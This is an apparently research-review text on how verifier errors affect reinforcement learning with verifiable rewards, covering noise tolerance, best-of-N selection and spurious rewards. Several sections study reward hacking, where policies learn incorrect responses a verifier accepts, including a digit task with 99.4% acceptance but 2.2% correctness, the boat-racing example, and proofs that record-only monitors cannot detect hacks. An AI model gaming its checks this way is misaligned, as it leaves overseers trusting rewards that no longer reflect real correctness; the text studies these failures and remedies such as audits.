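Finite groups add random fluctuations, which Rad and colleagues compare to genetic drift. These shrink in proportion to the square root of the group size. Extra rollouts per prompt should help most when J is small, because the pull towards correct answers is then weak and the fluctuations could outweigh it for a long time.

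The model also leaves out the KL penalty, which discourages the policy from drifting away from a reference model. With this penalty, w settles where the pull of the reward balances the pull of the reference, and a weaker verifier pulls less hard. Suppose the reference model is right half the time, and the penalty is strong enough to stop a perfectly verified policy at 93% accuracy. If the verifier instead made random errors on 10% of correct answers and 10% of incorrect ones, the policy would stop at 89% accuracy, according to the balance equation that Rad and colleagues give. With 25% errors each way, it would stop at 82%. More samples wouldn't change these end points, because the equation already averages over infinitely many.

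### Errors that repeat

The calculations so far assume that a verifier's errors are independent, but those of real verifiers mostly aren't. A rule-based checker that rejects "0.5" once will reject it every time. Gupta and Joshi cite a measured intraclass correlation of 0.53 for a verifier's failures within a group of eight rollouts (0 would mean no clustering, 1 that all eight fail together). By the standard formula for clustered samples, eight such rollouts carry about as much information as 1.7 independent ones. That estimate is probably too low, because some of the clustering may be due to the difficulty of the prompts.

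If a verifier repeats an error within a prompt but its errors have no pattern across prompts, more rollouts won't average them out. More distinct prompts might, because the policy shares its parameters across prompts. Neither will remove an error that follows the same pattern across prompts, because the pattern recurs on every new problem.

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) analyses a verifier that accepts every correct response and also some incorrect ones, which the paper calls hacks. In its model, the policy follows the exact gradient of the average reward, as it would with unlimited samples. Averaging over more samples therefore can't remove any harm that remains in the model.

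Let p be the probability of a correct response, h the probability of a hack, and $a = p + h$ the total probability of acceptance. Let q = h/a be the share of accepted responses that are hacks. Training on the exact gradient can never lower a. For correctness,

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = (1-q)\frac{da}{dt} - a\,\frac{dq}{dt}$$

Rising acceptance increases correctness, while a growing share of hacks among accepted responses reduces it. When the second effect is larger, correctness falls even as the reward rises. The share of hacks can grow without correctness falling if acceptance rises fast enough to compensate.

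Whether q grows depends on how the policy's parameters connect the different kinds of response. Let $s_C$, $s_H$ and $s_R$ be the directions in parameter space that most increase the log-probability of correct responses, hacks and rejected responses. Moya and colleagues show that

$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{h}{p} = a(1-a)\Big[(s_H-s_C)\cdot(s_C-s_R) + q\,\lVert s_H-s_C\rVert^2\Big]$$

They call the squared term "hack bias". It is never negative, and it grows with q, because common hacks contribute more to the gradient than rare ones. The other term is "leakage", which is positive if whatever makes the policy prefer correct responses to rejected ones also makes it prefer hacks to correct responses. If leakage is negative enough, the share of hacks shrinks.

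The smallest example has one correct response, one hack and one rejected response, each with its own adjustable logit. In that case the log-odds of a hack over a correct response grow at a rate of $(1-a)(h-p)$, so whichever of the two is more common gains on the other. Suppose the policy starts out correct 2% of the time and hacks 3% of the time. Solving the equations gives the following path:

| Stage of training | Correct | Hack | Rejected | J |
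|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2% | 3% | 95% | 0.97 |
| Correctness at its highest | 15% | 58% | 27% | 0.32 |
| Verifier accepts 99% | 5% | 94% | 1% | 0.01 |

Someone who audited this verifier at the start of training would find an FPR of about 3% and no false negatives, and would probably consider it very good. If the policy had started with 3% correct responses and 2% hacks, J would have been 0.98, and training would have ended with 94% correct. The initial value of J is therefore nearly the same for a run that succeeds and one that fails.

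J also stays above zero throughout, even though correctness falls from 15% to 5%, which breaks the rule that the sign of J decides the direction of learning. The rule holds in the model by Rad and colleagues because every wrong response has the same chance of acceptance. The probability of wrong answers in that model spreads out evenly among them, so no particular mistake benefits. Here one wrong response always passes and the other never does, so the FPR rises as the hack becomes more common.

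Moya and colleagues caution that a neural network may not behave like the three-logit example, but they found a similar dependence on the starting point in a somewhat richer toy problem. When hacks made up half of the accepted responses at the start, correctness fell throughout training. When they made up 30%, correctness rose and then fell, and at 10% it improved along with the reward. They also trained a small language model, Qwen2-0.5B, to replace digits according to a set of rules, using a verifier that checked only the last two digits. Every prompt contained a hint that was wrong except for its last two digits. After GRPO training, the verifier accepted 99.4% of responses, but only 2.2% were correct. The experiment shows that the mechanism can occur outside the equations, but not how often it would occur in ordinary training, because the setup strongly encourages the hack.

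### What the training record can't reveal

Moya and colleagues prove that, in general, a team can't notice and remove the hacks in a run, however much data it collects, if the data contain only prompts, responses, the verifier's verdicts, and quantities computed from these.

The proof compares a world where every response the verifier accepts is correct with one where some accepted responses are hacks. The same training program runs in both worlds with the same random seed. At each step, it picks the same prompt and samples the same response, the verifier gives the same verdict, and the program makes the same update. By induction, the two training records are identical. A monitor that uses only this record must therefore raise an alarm in both worlds or in neither, so it either gives a false alarm or misses the hacks.

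Knowing that hacks exist isn't enough to identify them. For any accepted response, some possible assignment of right and wrong makes the monitor's label wrong at least half the time. It also follows that no rule for adjusting the training from this record alone can guarantee fewer hacks without reducing correct responses. Swapping the hacks and the correct responses can leave the record unchanged, so an adjustment that helps in one case will do damage in the other. A longer record from the same verifier doesn't help, because it would also be the same in both cases.

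These are worst-case results, so they don't show that monitoring is useless. A person who sees that an accepted response is blank knows it's wrong, because she knows something about the task that isn't in the record. Moya and colleagues accept this and note that such knowledge rules out some of the possible worlds the proof relies on.

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues studied the underlying idea before RLVR, in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017), which considers agents whose observed reward can differ from the true one in particular states. Their best-known example is an agent in a boat-racing game that earned a high score by circling in a lagoon and hitting the same targets, while losing every race. They pair each possible world with another in which the true reward is 1 minus the original and the corruption reverses it again, so the agent observes the same rewards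 in both. An agent that does well in one world therefore does badly in the other. Without some assumption about the corruption, no agent can guarantee a worst-case loss less than half that of the worst possible agent.

Allowing every conceivable corruption may make the problem unreasonably hard, so Everitt and colleagues also consider an easy environment where high rewards are common, the agent can move freely, and at most two states are corrupt. They construct cases where a Bayesian agent that knows about the corruption still ends up permanently in a bad state. With 100 states that might be corrupt, its average loss approaches 0.99 out of a maximum of 1. Visiting the bad state again doesn't help, because the agent can observe that state's reward only from inside it, where the same corruption applies every time.

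Their positive result assumes that the agent can observe a state's reward from other states, and that at most k of those other viewpoints are corrupt. The agent can then learn the true reward if at least one viewpoint is known to be safe, or if it has more than 2k viewpoints and takes a majority vote. In RLVR, the closest equivalent to these viewpoints would be several different verifiers. The vote works only if most of them are right about the same response, which is doubtful when the verifiers are similar. Gupta and Joshi report a finding that nine frontier models used as judges provide the equivalent of only about two independent votes.

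### What audits add

The safe viewpoint here is an audit, which Moya and colleagues define as a check that reveals whether an accepted response is really correct. They use audited hacks to compute a correction that makes such responses less likely. On its own, this correction can also suppress correct responses, because hacks and correct responses share parameters. The method therefore removes the part of the correction that would change how fast acceptance rises. Total acceptance then grows at the same rate as before, so any probability the correction takes from hacks goes to correct responses.

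The correction provably lowers the probability of hacks and raises that of correct responses, as long as it is stronger than the pressure towards hacking. The proof assumes that the audits cover every hack the policy produces, that the verifier has no false negatives, and that the updates follow exact gradients. In the digit-replacement task, correctness was 2.2% without audits, 95.2% with audits of a random quarter of accepted responses, and 97.2% with audits of all of them.

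Auditing only some responses can work if they are chosen at random, because the remaining error is then sampling error, which more audits reduce. If a team audits each accepted response with a known probability and the audits are accurate, it can weight each hack it finds by one over that probability to get an estimate that is correct on average. When audits are very rare, the weights become large and the estimate noisy, and a single correction may even go in the wrong direction.

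### Choosing the best of many samples

A team can also use a verifier without any training. In best-of-N selection, the policy writes N responses and the team submits the one that the verifier scores highest. In rejection sampling, the policy keeps generating responses until one scores above a threshold. Both methods use more computing time to improve accuracy, so they raise, in a different form, the question of whether more samples can average out a verifier's errors.

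Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025) prove in *ROC-n-reroll* that a verifier's ROC curve determines how accurate best-of-N and rejection sampling can be. The curve plots the share of correct responses the verifier accepts against the share of incorrect responses it accepts (its FPR), as the threshold varies. With unlimited computing time, both methods reach the same accuracy, which depends on the curve's slope near the origin, where the verifier accepts almost nothing. By Bayes' rule, a slope of 9 multiplies the odds of a correct answer by 9, so a policy that is right half the time would reach 90%, and one that is right 10% of the time would reach 50%.

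Dorner and colleagues also show that results with little compute generally can't predict results with a lot. High-compute results depend on the curve near the origin, and two verifiers can differ there even if their curves match in the parts that determine low-compute results. J generally can't predict high-compute results either, because it describes the verifier at a single threshold.

*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) considers a verifier that only accepts or rejects, and a system that submits a random accepted response. False positives lower the system's success rate by at most N times the false positive rate, where N is the number of samples. With a false positive rate of 0.1% and 16 samples, the loss is at most 1.6 percentage points, so false positives make little difference. As N grows, the success rate levels off at the verifier's precision, which is the share of accepted responses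 that are correct. With 10% errors each way and a policy that is right 5% of the time, that limit is 32%. The chance of submitting a correct answer is 29% with 16 samples and 32% with 100, whereas without false positives it would be 52% and 99%. Asking the verifier about the same response again doesn't solve this, because repeated verdicts on one response aren't independent.

Reddy M and Karmakar (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Cognition*, get a neat result for verifiers that give continuous scores. Suppose the score P and the true quality G both follow standard normal distributions with correlation ρ. One can then write

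$$G = \rho P + \sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,Z$$

where Z is noise that has nothing to do with the score. Picking the highest P tells us nothing about Z, which averages zero. So the expected quality of the chosen response is ρ times what a perfect verifier would achieve with the same N, and this holds for every N. A verifier with ρ = 0.5 gets half the gain from ten samples and half the gain from ten thousand.

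Compensating for an imperfect verifier takes many more samples, because the gain from best-of-N grows slowly with N. In the limit of large N, a verifier with correlation ρ needs $N^{1/\rho^2}$ samples to match a perfect one with N. For ρ = 0.5, matching 16 samples would therefore take $16^4$ = 65,536. The formula overestimates the number needed when N is small, by up to a factor of 24 in this range, but matching 16 samples would still take a few thousand.

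Reddy M and Karmakar also found that ρ is a poor predictor outside the normal model. In a task where the policy wrote short programs, a learned verifier with a measured correlation of about 0.50 achieved only 0.32 of a perfect verifier's result at N = 4,096. Some language-model judges with a correlation of just 0.12 achieved 0.74 at N = 32, because they ranked the top few responses well. In all their tests, though, extra samples still helped more when the verifier was more faithful.

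These results for selection from a fixed policy don't carry over directly to training. For accept-or-reject verdicts with random errors, the sampling multiplier in the first table equals 1/ρ², where ρ is the correlation between verdict and truth. At a correlation of 0.5, training therefore needs four times as many rollouts as it would with a perfect verifier, while selection in the normal model needs the fourth power of the number of samples. The verifier that limits best-of-N to 32% could in principle train the same policy from 5% to nearly 100%, because each update makes correct answers more common, which raises the verifier's precision. But if the policy can exploit the verifier's false positives, each update can make the hack more common and the next verdict less reliable.

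## How much random error can training tolerate?

In theory, a policy can still learn from a verifier that makes random errors, though more slowly, as long as J is above zero. Researchers have tested this by flipping rewards at known rates during training. Most policies still improved with 10% to 30% of the verdicts wrong, often finishing within a few points of a run with no flipped rewards. Some did far worse, and J alone doesn't explain which ones.

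### Runs with flipped rewards

Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small general model, to write Python programs. They used GRPO for two passes through the training problems and averaged several runs. As their theory predicts, accuracy on held-out problems rose when J was positive and fell when it was negative. But the runs with positive J didn't all reach the same accuracy in two passes. In the scores Gupta and Joshi list, clean training reached 20.8%. At J = 0.3, the policy reached 16.0% when most errors were false negatives and 14.6% when most were false positives. It had started at about 13%, so the noisy runs made roughly 40% and 20% of the clean run's gain.

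Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) report a much more optimistic result in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*. They used PPO and flipped rewards by question, so every rollout for an affected question got the wrong reward. According to Gupta and Joshi, Qwen2.5-7B's score on MATH-500 rose from 4.82% to 72.02% with 40% of questions flipped, compared with 75.85% with clean rewards. Flipping 40% of verdicts leaves J at 0.2, so the policy kept about 95% of the gain from clean rewards with a fifth of the signal, but it learned nothing when 50% were flipped.

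The starting score of 4.82% is oddly low, though. Cai and colleagues measured 47.5% on the same benchmark for the untrained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a much smaller model built for mathematics. Qwen2.5-7B probably could already solve many of the problems but didn't format its answers as the checker expected. Part of the 67-point gain may therefore come from learning the format, which seems easy even with a very noisy reward.

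In the same study, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with only 30% of questions flipped, although J was 0.4. This model may just be harder to train. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye, 2026), it was trained on programming problems without any flipped rewards, and its score still fell from a peak of 0.658 to 0.505. Noise may have sped up a decline that could have happened anyway.

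The widest range of losses, from 0.2 to 30.7 points depending on the model, comes from *Noise-corrected GRPO* (El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues, 2025), as summarized by Gupta and Joshi. El Mansouri and colleagues flipped the rewards of individual rollouts. Their training objective included a KL penalty, and they prove that with this penalty, noise lowers the accuracy at which the policy settles, though it stays above the reference model's. They also left out clipping, which usually limits how far one update can move the policy. Restoring it in a short test raised the noisy result by about 6 points, so part of the loss was due to the training setup.

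### How firm is the 15% figure?

Plesner and colleagues ran the most detailed experiments. They trained Qwen3 8B with GRPO on 374 short Python problems, each with three tests, and sampled 16 rollouts per prompt. A rollout's reward was the share of tests it passed. In their main experiment they flipped all the test results for a whole group of rollouts with probability p. They scored the trained policies with correct test results on 90 other problems, averaging two evaluations late in training:

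| Groups flipped | J | Runs | Score | Difference from clean, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 4 | 0.890 | | |
| 10% | 0.8 | 6 | 0.884 | −0.6 | −3.0 to +1.8 |
| 20% | 0.6 | 4 | 0.884 | −0.6 | −2.9 to +1.8 |
| 30% | 0.4 | 4 | 0.870 | −2.0 | −4.2 to +0.2 |
| 40% | 0.2 | 4 | 0.806 | −8.4 | −13.1 to −3.8 |

Other researchers have cited this work for a fairly definite threshold. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026), for example, cites it for the claim that RLVR tolerates up to 15% random noise with little loss. But in the latest version of the work, Plesner and colleagues say that their averages don't establish a general tolerance threshold. At 20% noise, the data are compatible with anything from a loss of almost 3 points to a small gain, and the intervals cover only the variation between runs on the same 90 problems.

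Even so, the losses at error rates up to 30% are small next to the effects of some ordinary training choices. One such choice is top-p, a sampling setting that excludes the least likely words when the policy generates text. Changing it from 1.00 to 0.95 during clean training cut Qwen3 8B's best score from 0.900 to 0.829. Someone with a verifier that makes 20% random errors might gain more from tuning the sampler than from fixing the verifier.

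But the errors in these runs were unusually easy to average out. Plesner and colleagues drew new flips each time a prompt came up, and by the late evaluations the policy had been through the training set about 33 times. With 20% flips, each problem gave a correct signal about 26 times and a reversed one about 7 times. A real checker that misreads an answer key would usually make the same mistake on all 33 passes.

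As in the run by Lv and colleagues, some of the improvement may also be formatting. A rollout without a code block got a reward of −0.25, and the noise never flipped this penalty. With 50% of groups flipped the test results carried no information, but the policy's best score still averaged 0.599, up from 0.487 before training. (It then fell in some runs, and the late average was 0.355.)

The effect of noise also depends on the measure of success. At 40% noise, the share of single attempts that passed all three tests fell from 81.4% to 75.6%, but the chance that at least one of 16 attempts passed stayed at 89.4%. So the policy trained with noise could still solve about as many problems, but less reliably.

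A small check outside programming found no loss from random error. On graduate-level science questions, Qwen3 8B scored 0.540 before training, 0.600 after clean training and 0.603 after training with 30% of groups flipped. This is weak evidence that the tolerance carries over to science, because each setting was run only once, the algorithm was slightly different, and clean training raised the score by only six points.

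### Flipping whole groups or single rollouts

The results for a group form a grid, with one row per rollout and one column per test. Plesner and colleagues compared four ways of flipping 10% of its entries: the whole grid at once, a column at a time, a row at a time, or each entry on its own. These are the best scores during training, with the number of runs in brackets:

| What flips together | Qwen3 8B | GLM4 9B |
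|---|---|---|
| Nothing (clean training) | 0.900 (4) | 0.905 (3) |
| Every test for every rollout in the group | 0.891 (6) | 0.900 (3) |
| One test, for every rollout in the group | 0.893 (2) | 0.891 (1) |
| Every test for one rollout | 0.864 (2) | 0.866 (1) |
| One test for one rollout | 0.854 (2) | 0.875 (1) |

Errors that affect a whole group of rollouts lower the score by at most 1.4 points, while errors that affect single rollouts lower it by 3.0 to 4.6 points. Many of these averages come from one or two runs, but both models show the same difference.

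The effect of a whole-group flip is easy to work out. It turns each reward $r_i$ into $1-r_i$. The group's mean m becomes $1-m$, and the standard deviation stays the same. A rollout's distance from the mean was $r_i - m$ and is now $(1-r_i)-(1-m) = -(r_i-m)$, so every advantage changes sign. If this happens with probability p, the expected advantage is

$$(1-p)A_i + p(-A_i) = (1-2p)A_i$$

The false-positive and false-negative rates both equal p here, so $1-2p$ is J. With 10% flips, the policy gets the correct update nine times out of ten and its exact opposite once, which leaves 80% of the signal on average. (This calculation ignores clipping and the format penalty. With clipping, an update and its opposite don't cancel completely once the policy has moved far enough, and the remainder pulls it back towards the previous policy.)

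Single flips weaken this average signal only slightly more than whole-group flips do, so the difference is unlikely to explain any extra damage they cause. In the plane puzzle, the average advantage of a correct rollout exceeded that of an incorrect one by 2.31 with a perfect verifier. The expected gap is 1.85 with 10% whole-group flips and 1.80 with 10% single flips.

A more likely cause is that single flips create reward differences in groups where every rollout deserves the same reward. With a perfect verifier, all the advantages in such a group are zero, and they remain zero after a whole-group flip because all the rewards change together. But if all 16 rollouts are correct and the verifier wrongly rejects one, that rollout gets an advantage of −3.75 and the others get +0.25 each, so the update pushes hard against a correct answer. With 10% single flips, about 81% of the groups that should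 have had no effect end up with mixed rewards.

These false signals cancel out on average but add a lot of variance, which grows as the policy improves and a larger share of groups is entirely correct. DAPO, a variant of GRPO, discards groups whose rewards are all the same, but this wouldn't help because the errors make the rewards differ. The same reasoning explains why flipping one test for every rollout did little harm, since a group with identical rewards still has identical rewards after the flip. Plesner and colleagues caution that this kind of algebra gives a reason to study the structure of noise but doesn't prove which structure trains better policies.

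### Do false positives cost more than false negatives?

The runs by Rad and colleagues suggest that false positives do more harm than false negatives, since false positives gave the lower score at the same J. The reason to worry about false negatives is that rule-based checkers produce so many of them. Gupta and Joshi report that *TinyV* raised a policy's score from 51.82 to 54.46 by using a small model to recover correct answers that a rule-based checker had rejected. This shows that false negatives are worth fixing in mathematics, but the comparison included no added false positives, so it doesn't show that false negatives are worse than an equal number of false positives.

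Plesner and colleagues trained Qwen3 8B under 25 combinations of the two error rates, which looks like the right experiment to settle the matter. Their method of adding errors made it impossible. For each group they drew two random decisions, one with probability FNR and one with probability FPR. If only the first came up, every pass became a fail. If only the second came up, every fail became a pass. In both cases all 16 rollouts ended up with the same reward, so every advantage was zero and the policy learned nothing from the group. If both came up, every result was reversed. Leaving the format penalty aside, the advantages in a group were therefore

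$$\mathbf{A}' = \begin{cases} \mathbf{A} & \text{with probability } (1-\mathrm{FNR})(1-\mathrm{FPR}) \\ -\mathbf{A} & \text{with probability } \mathrm{FNR}\cdot\mathrm{FPR} \\ \mathbf{0} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Swapping the two rates doesn't change the result of this formula. With an FNR of 5% and an FPR of 50%, 47.5% of groups give the correct update, 2.5% give the reverse and half give none, and the same is true with the rates exchanged. The policy's best score was slightly lower with more false positives (0.878) than with more false negatives (0.896), but the training signal had the same distribution in both runs, so the difference must be chance. With rates of 15% and 50%, the difference goes the other way (0.886 with more false positives and 0.860 with more false negatives). The format penalty can't explain either difference, because it favours neither kind of error.

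Rad and colleagues' design doesn't have this flaw, but it covers only a policy that was wrong about 80% of the time or more. Under their equation, the less harmful kind of error changes once the policy is right more than half the time, so the dispute may have no general answer. A useful experiment would flip the rewards of individual rollouts in each direction, holding J constant, for one policy that usually fails and another that usually succeeds.

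### Correcting for known error rates

Cai and colleagues test two ways of adjusting the rewards when the error rates are known. Their "backward" correction uses the surrogate reward from earlier, computed from the observed reward $\tilde r$:

$$\hat r = \frac{\tilde r - \mathrm{FPR}}{J}$$

With an FPR of 10% and an FNR of 20%, J = 0.7. An accepted response now gets 0.9/0.7 = 1.29 and a rejected one gets −0.1/0.7 = −0.14. The verifier accepts a correct response 80% of the time, so a correct response gets an average reward of 0.8 × 1.29 − 0.2 × 0.14 = 1. The same calculation gives an average of 0 for an incorrect response. A perfect verifier would give the same two averages.

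The correction increases the variance of the reward by a factor of 1/J², because it puts accepted and rejected responses 1/J apart instead of 1. At J = 0.7, the variance roughly doubles. With an FPR of 40% and an FNR of 50%, J is 0.1, so every accepted response gets +6, every rejected one gets −4, and the variance is 100 times as large. Small mistakes in the estimated rates also matter more when J is small. In Cai and colleagues' tests, performance held up when they underestimated the noise but got worse when they overestimated it, since overestimating makes the estimate of J too small.

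Their "forward" correction avoids the division and doesn't need the FPR, which can be hard to estimate. It gives each accepted response a weight of FNR and each rejected one a weight of FNR − 1, which are +0.2 and −0.8 in the same example. The weight of a correct response then averages 0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.8 = 0, and that of an incorrect response averages 0.1 × 0.2 − 0.9 × 0.8 = −0.7, which is −J. Training makes incorrect responses less likely, which shifts their probability to correct ones. The average update points in the same direction as with a perfect verifier and is J times as long.

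GRPO's standardization would cancel both corrections, so Cai and colleagues don't divide by the group's standard deviation, and in the forward method they don't subtract the group's mean either. The corrected runs therefore differ from the uncorrected ones in the training algorithm as well as in the correction, which makes the results harder to interpret.

### Gains under artificial and natural errors

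Cai and colleagues trained small models on mathematics problems with those same error rates, 10% and 20%, and averaged the results over five random seeds. They report that both corrections nearly matched training with clean rewards. Uncorrected noise was surprisingly harmful in one test, where Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct's accuracy on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, fell from 73.9% to 43.9% after noisy training. With the two corrections, its accuracy was 73.8% and 74.2%.

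They also tested errors that break their own assumptions, with an FPR of 20% and an FNR of either 5% or 45%, depending on the answer's format. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B averaged 20.3% on six benchmarks before training, 17.6% after uncorrected training, 31.2% with the backward correction and 31.9% with the forward correction.

This result looks too good for the corrections alone to explain. Each one treats all accepted responses alike and all rejected responses alike, so neither distinguishes rejections due to format from other rejections. The forward weight is the observed reward minus a constant, and Cai and colleagues note that subtracting a constant doesn't change the average update. The estimated FNR can still affect training through small batches, clipping and the KL penalty. But much of the gain could come from dropping GRPO's standardization, and none of their five conditions drops it without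 also adding a correction.

El Mansouri and colleagues report a similarly puzzling result. Llama-3.2-1B did better when trained on artificially noisy rewards with their correction than when trained on clean rewards. A correction can at best recover the information in the clean reward, so something else must have helped, perhaps chance or, as they suggest, a regularizing effect.

Natural errors are a better test, because nobody knows their rates in advance. Cai and colleagues estimated the FNR of a rule-based checker during training by sending a random tenth of the rejected responses to TinyV. Suppose the checker accepts 80 responses and rejects 100, and TinyV overturns 2 of the 10 it sees. That implies about 20 false negatives among 100 correct responses, or an FNR of 20%. The estimate assumes that the checker never accepts a wrong answer and that TinyV is right whenever it overturns a rejection.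 The average scores on the six benchmarks were:

| Model | Before training | Rule-based rewards | With appeals to TinyV | With appeals and forward correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 20.3 | 31.6 | 30.1 | 33.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 45.2 | 50.8 | 51.2 | 53.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 12.6 | 15.9 | 14.1 | 17.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 25.2 | 41.1 | 39.3 | 43.1 |

The full method beat plain rule-based rewards by 1.4 to 2.4 points on every model. Restoring the rejected answers without the correction lowered the score on three of the four models, perhaps because TinyV accepted some wrong answers. With the full method, the chance of solving a problem at least once in eight attempts rose for two models and fell slightly for the other two.

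El Mansouri and colleagues estimated the error rates of existing reward models from data and trained with a correction they devised for those errors. The largest gains they report over the same reward models without the correction are 6.7 points in mathematics and 1.5 in code.

All these methods use average error rates, so they can't identify which verdicts are wrong. They are therefore poorly suited to a faulty answer key, which pushes the policy in the same wrong direction every time. Bridgewater AIA Labs' *Noisy Data Breaks RLVR* (2026) gives a pessimistic assessment of algorithmic fixes for that problem.

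## What happens when the answer key is wrong?

In a 2025 experiment, a policy's score rose by 24 points after training on answer keys that were all wrong. Training should have made the policy worse, because a verifier with such keys never accepts a correct answer and sometimes accepts an incorrect one, which makes J negative. Later experiments suggest that most of the gain had little to do with the keys, and that wrong keys do considerable damage when they match mistakes the policy already tends to make.

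### Gains from random and wrong rewards

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO on DeepScaleR problems and changed only the rule for giving rewards. To get wrong labels, they took the untrained model's most common answer to each problem and kept the problems where that answer didn't match the key. The model started at 49.4% on MATH-500 and improved with every reward they tried:

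| What the verifier accepted | Gain on MATH-500, in points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The model's most common answer, right or wrong | 27.1 |
| The model's most common answer, only on problems where it was marked wrong | 24.1 |
| A random half of all responses | 21.4 |
| Any response with a boxed final answer | 13.8 |

The random reward has a J of zero, and it still gave almost three quarters of the gain from correct answers.

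The effect was much weaker for other models and on newer problems. Llama and OLMo scores mostly stayed flat or fell with the random and wrong rewards. Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained little on AIME 2025, a competition whose problems are newer than the model's training data. Correct labels had a clear advantage there, and the other rewards changed the score by −0.4 to +4.5 points.

Shao and colleagues traced part of the gain to the model's habit of writing Python code, which it couldn't run, so it made up the output. Before training, 65% of its responses contained code, and these were correct 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the rest. Training with random rewards raised the share of responses with code to as much as 95.6%. Starting every response with "Let's solve this using Python" raised accuracy from 49.4% to 64.4% without any training, which is about 70% of the gain from random rewards.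 The same sentence more than halved the score of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which doesn't have this habit.

Code can't be the whole explanation, though. When Shao and colleagues rewarded responses for matching wrong labels only if they contained no Python, the score on MATH-500 rose just as much. They suggest that many wrong labels are close to the correct answers, so most of the reasoning that leads to them is sound. A response also has to end in a readable answer to match any label, so rewarding matches with wrong labels still trains the model to use the right format.

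### Clipping, memorization and model strength

Random rewards are equally likely to raise or lower each response's probability, so on average they shouldn't move the policy. Shao and colleagues attribute the movement that does occur to clipping. In their setup, GRPO stops raising a token's probability once it is 20% above its value before the update, and stops lowering it once it is 20% below. The random increases and decreases cancel within this range, but outside it only changes back towards the range remain.

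*Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the consequence with two tokens, using a 20% limit. A token that starts with a probability of 0.5 can leave the band at 0.6 or 0.4, so it gets pushed back from both sides. A token that starts at 0.85 would have to reach 1.02 to leave at the top, which is impossible, so the only remaining push is upwards. The same is true of every token that starts above 1/1.2, or about 0.83. Random rewards would then strengthen the model's confident habits, and accuracy would rise if those habits are good.

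When Shao and colleagues switched clipping off, the gains didn't reappear within 650 steps, although accuracy in repeat runs with other random seeds sometimes rose or fell by chance. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) ran the same comparison several times in *Exploration vs Exploitation* and found roughly the opposite, with accuracy often improving without clipping and sometimes declining with it. They also calculate that clipping contributes less than a seventeenth as much to the update as the unclipped part. That calculation isn't decisive, because random contributions mostly cancel over many updates while a small consistent one adds up. But the conflicting runs make it hard to believe that clipping is the main cause of the gains.

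Wu and colleagues' explanation is that the model had already seen the test. When they gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, it reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases and gave the right answer in 53.6%, compared with 3.8% and 2.4% for Llama-3.1-8B. On LiveMathBench, a set published after the Qwen model, Qwen's completion rate fell to zero and only 2% of its answers were right.

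To test the explanation, they generated arithmetic expressions with five or ten steps, which no model could have memorized, and trained on 700 problems of each length. Correct rewards led to steady improvement, until the policy did better on average than the best of 16 attempts by the untrained model. Random rewards gave unstable results and no reliable gain, and inverted rewards quickly ruined the policy. The comparison isn't perfectly even, because the correct reward gave partial credit for close answers, while the random one gave full credit or none. Long arithmetic also tests only a narrow part of mathematics.

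Some of the original gain seems to come from recovering points lost to the prompt format, rather than from memory or reasoning. Qwen2.5-Math-7B scores much lower when the test wraps each problem in the official chat format, which the base model hadn't learned to use. Wu and colleagues found that training mostly brought the model back to the score it already had without that format. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu also criticize the baselines, arguing that if training is supposed to improve reasoning, the trained model should at least beat the original model with a few worked examples in its prompt.

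Chen and colleagues reject contamination as the full explanation and point to the model's strength relative to the problems. A version of Llama-3.1-8B trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs rose from 65.6% to 76.6% on MATH-500 within 100 steps of random rewards without clipping, before the run broke down. It also improved with clipping. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a weaker model that may have seen the same test problems, gained less. Qwen2.5-Math-7B stopped improving when it was trained on harder problems. So contamination isn't enough to produce the effect. It's less clear whether the effect can occur without contamination, since Chen and colleagues note that both Llama-3.1-8B and DeepSeek-R1 show signs of having seen MATH-500.

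Their theory doesn't settle this either. In a group of G rollouts with $n_c$ correct ones, they work out how much of the reward above the group average, summed over the correct rollouts, random rewards remove. The expected loss is

$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta] = \frac{n_c\,(G-n_c)}{G}$$

This also equals the total a perfect verifier would have given, so on average there is nothing to learn from. The formula helps explain why random rewards do little damage to a policy that is nearly always right, but not why such a policy would improve. It also gives the same loss of 3 whether 4 or 12 of 16 rollouts are correct.

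*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) searches a Qwen model for the layers that switch it from reasoning to recall. Its tests count a problem as leaked if the model gets it wrong before training and right afterwards, which assumes much of what is in dispute.

The explanations are fairly compatible. A model can have both memorized answers and a habit of writing Python before this training, and a nearly meaningless reward might bring out either. In the revised abstract of February 2026, Shao and colleagues warn that large gains on Qwen models needn't reflect any real improvement in capability. Baroian and Berger (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *Prompt Replay*, when the results of tuning a training method on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B didn't carry over to other model families. A 20-point gain on MATH-500 by a Qwen model of this kind is therefore weak evidence that the verifier was good enough, because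 random rewards can produce the same gain.

### Labels that are really wrong

Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, checked a random sample of 20 supposedly wrong labels from Shao and colleagues' dataset and found that 8 were correct. These had been counted as wrong because the answer key was incomplete or the checker had missed an equivalent form.

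Zhu and Kang then checked the whole dataset. GPT-5 Pro listed every valid answer it could find for each problem, and Math-Verify compared the label with that list. GPT-5 judged the labels that still appeared to be wrong. They checked 100 of these cases by hand, added the judge's mistakes to its instructions, and repeated this on a fresh sample. The judge made no mistakes in the last 100 cases, which puts its error rate below about 3% with 95% confidence. They removed 16.4% of the labels, leaving 12,769 problems. At that rate, only about one in a hundred samples of 20 would contain 8 or more correct labels, so the first 20 must have been an unlucky draw or a stricter test.

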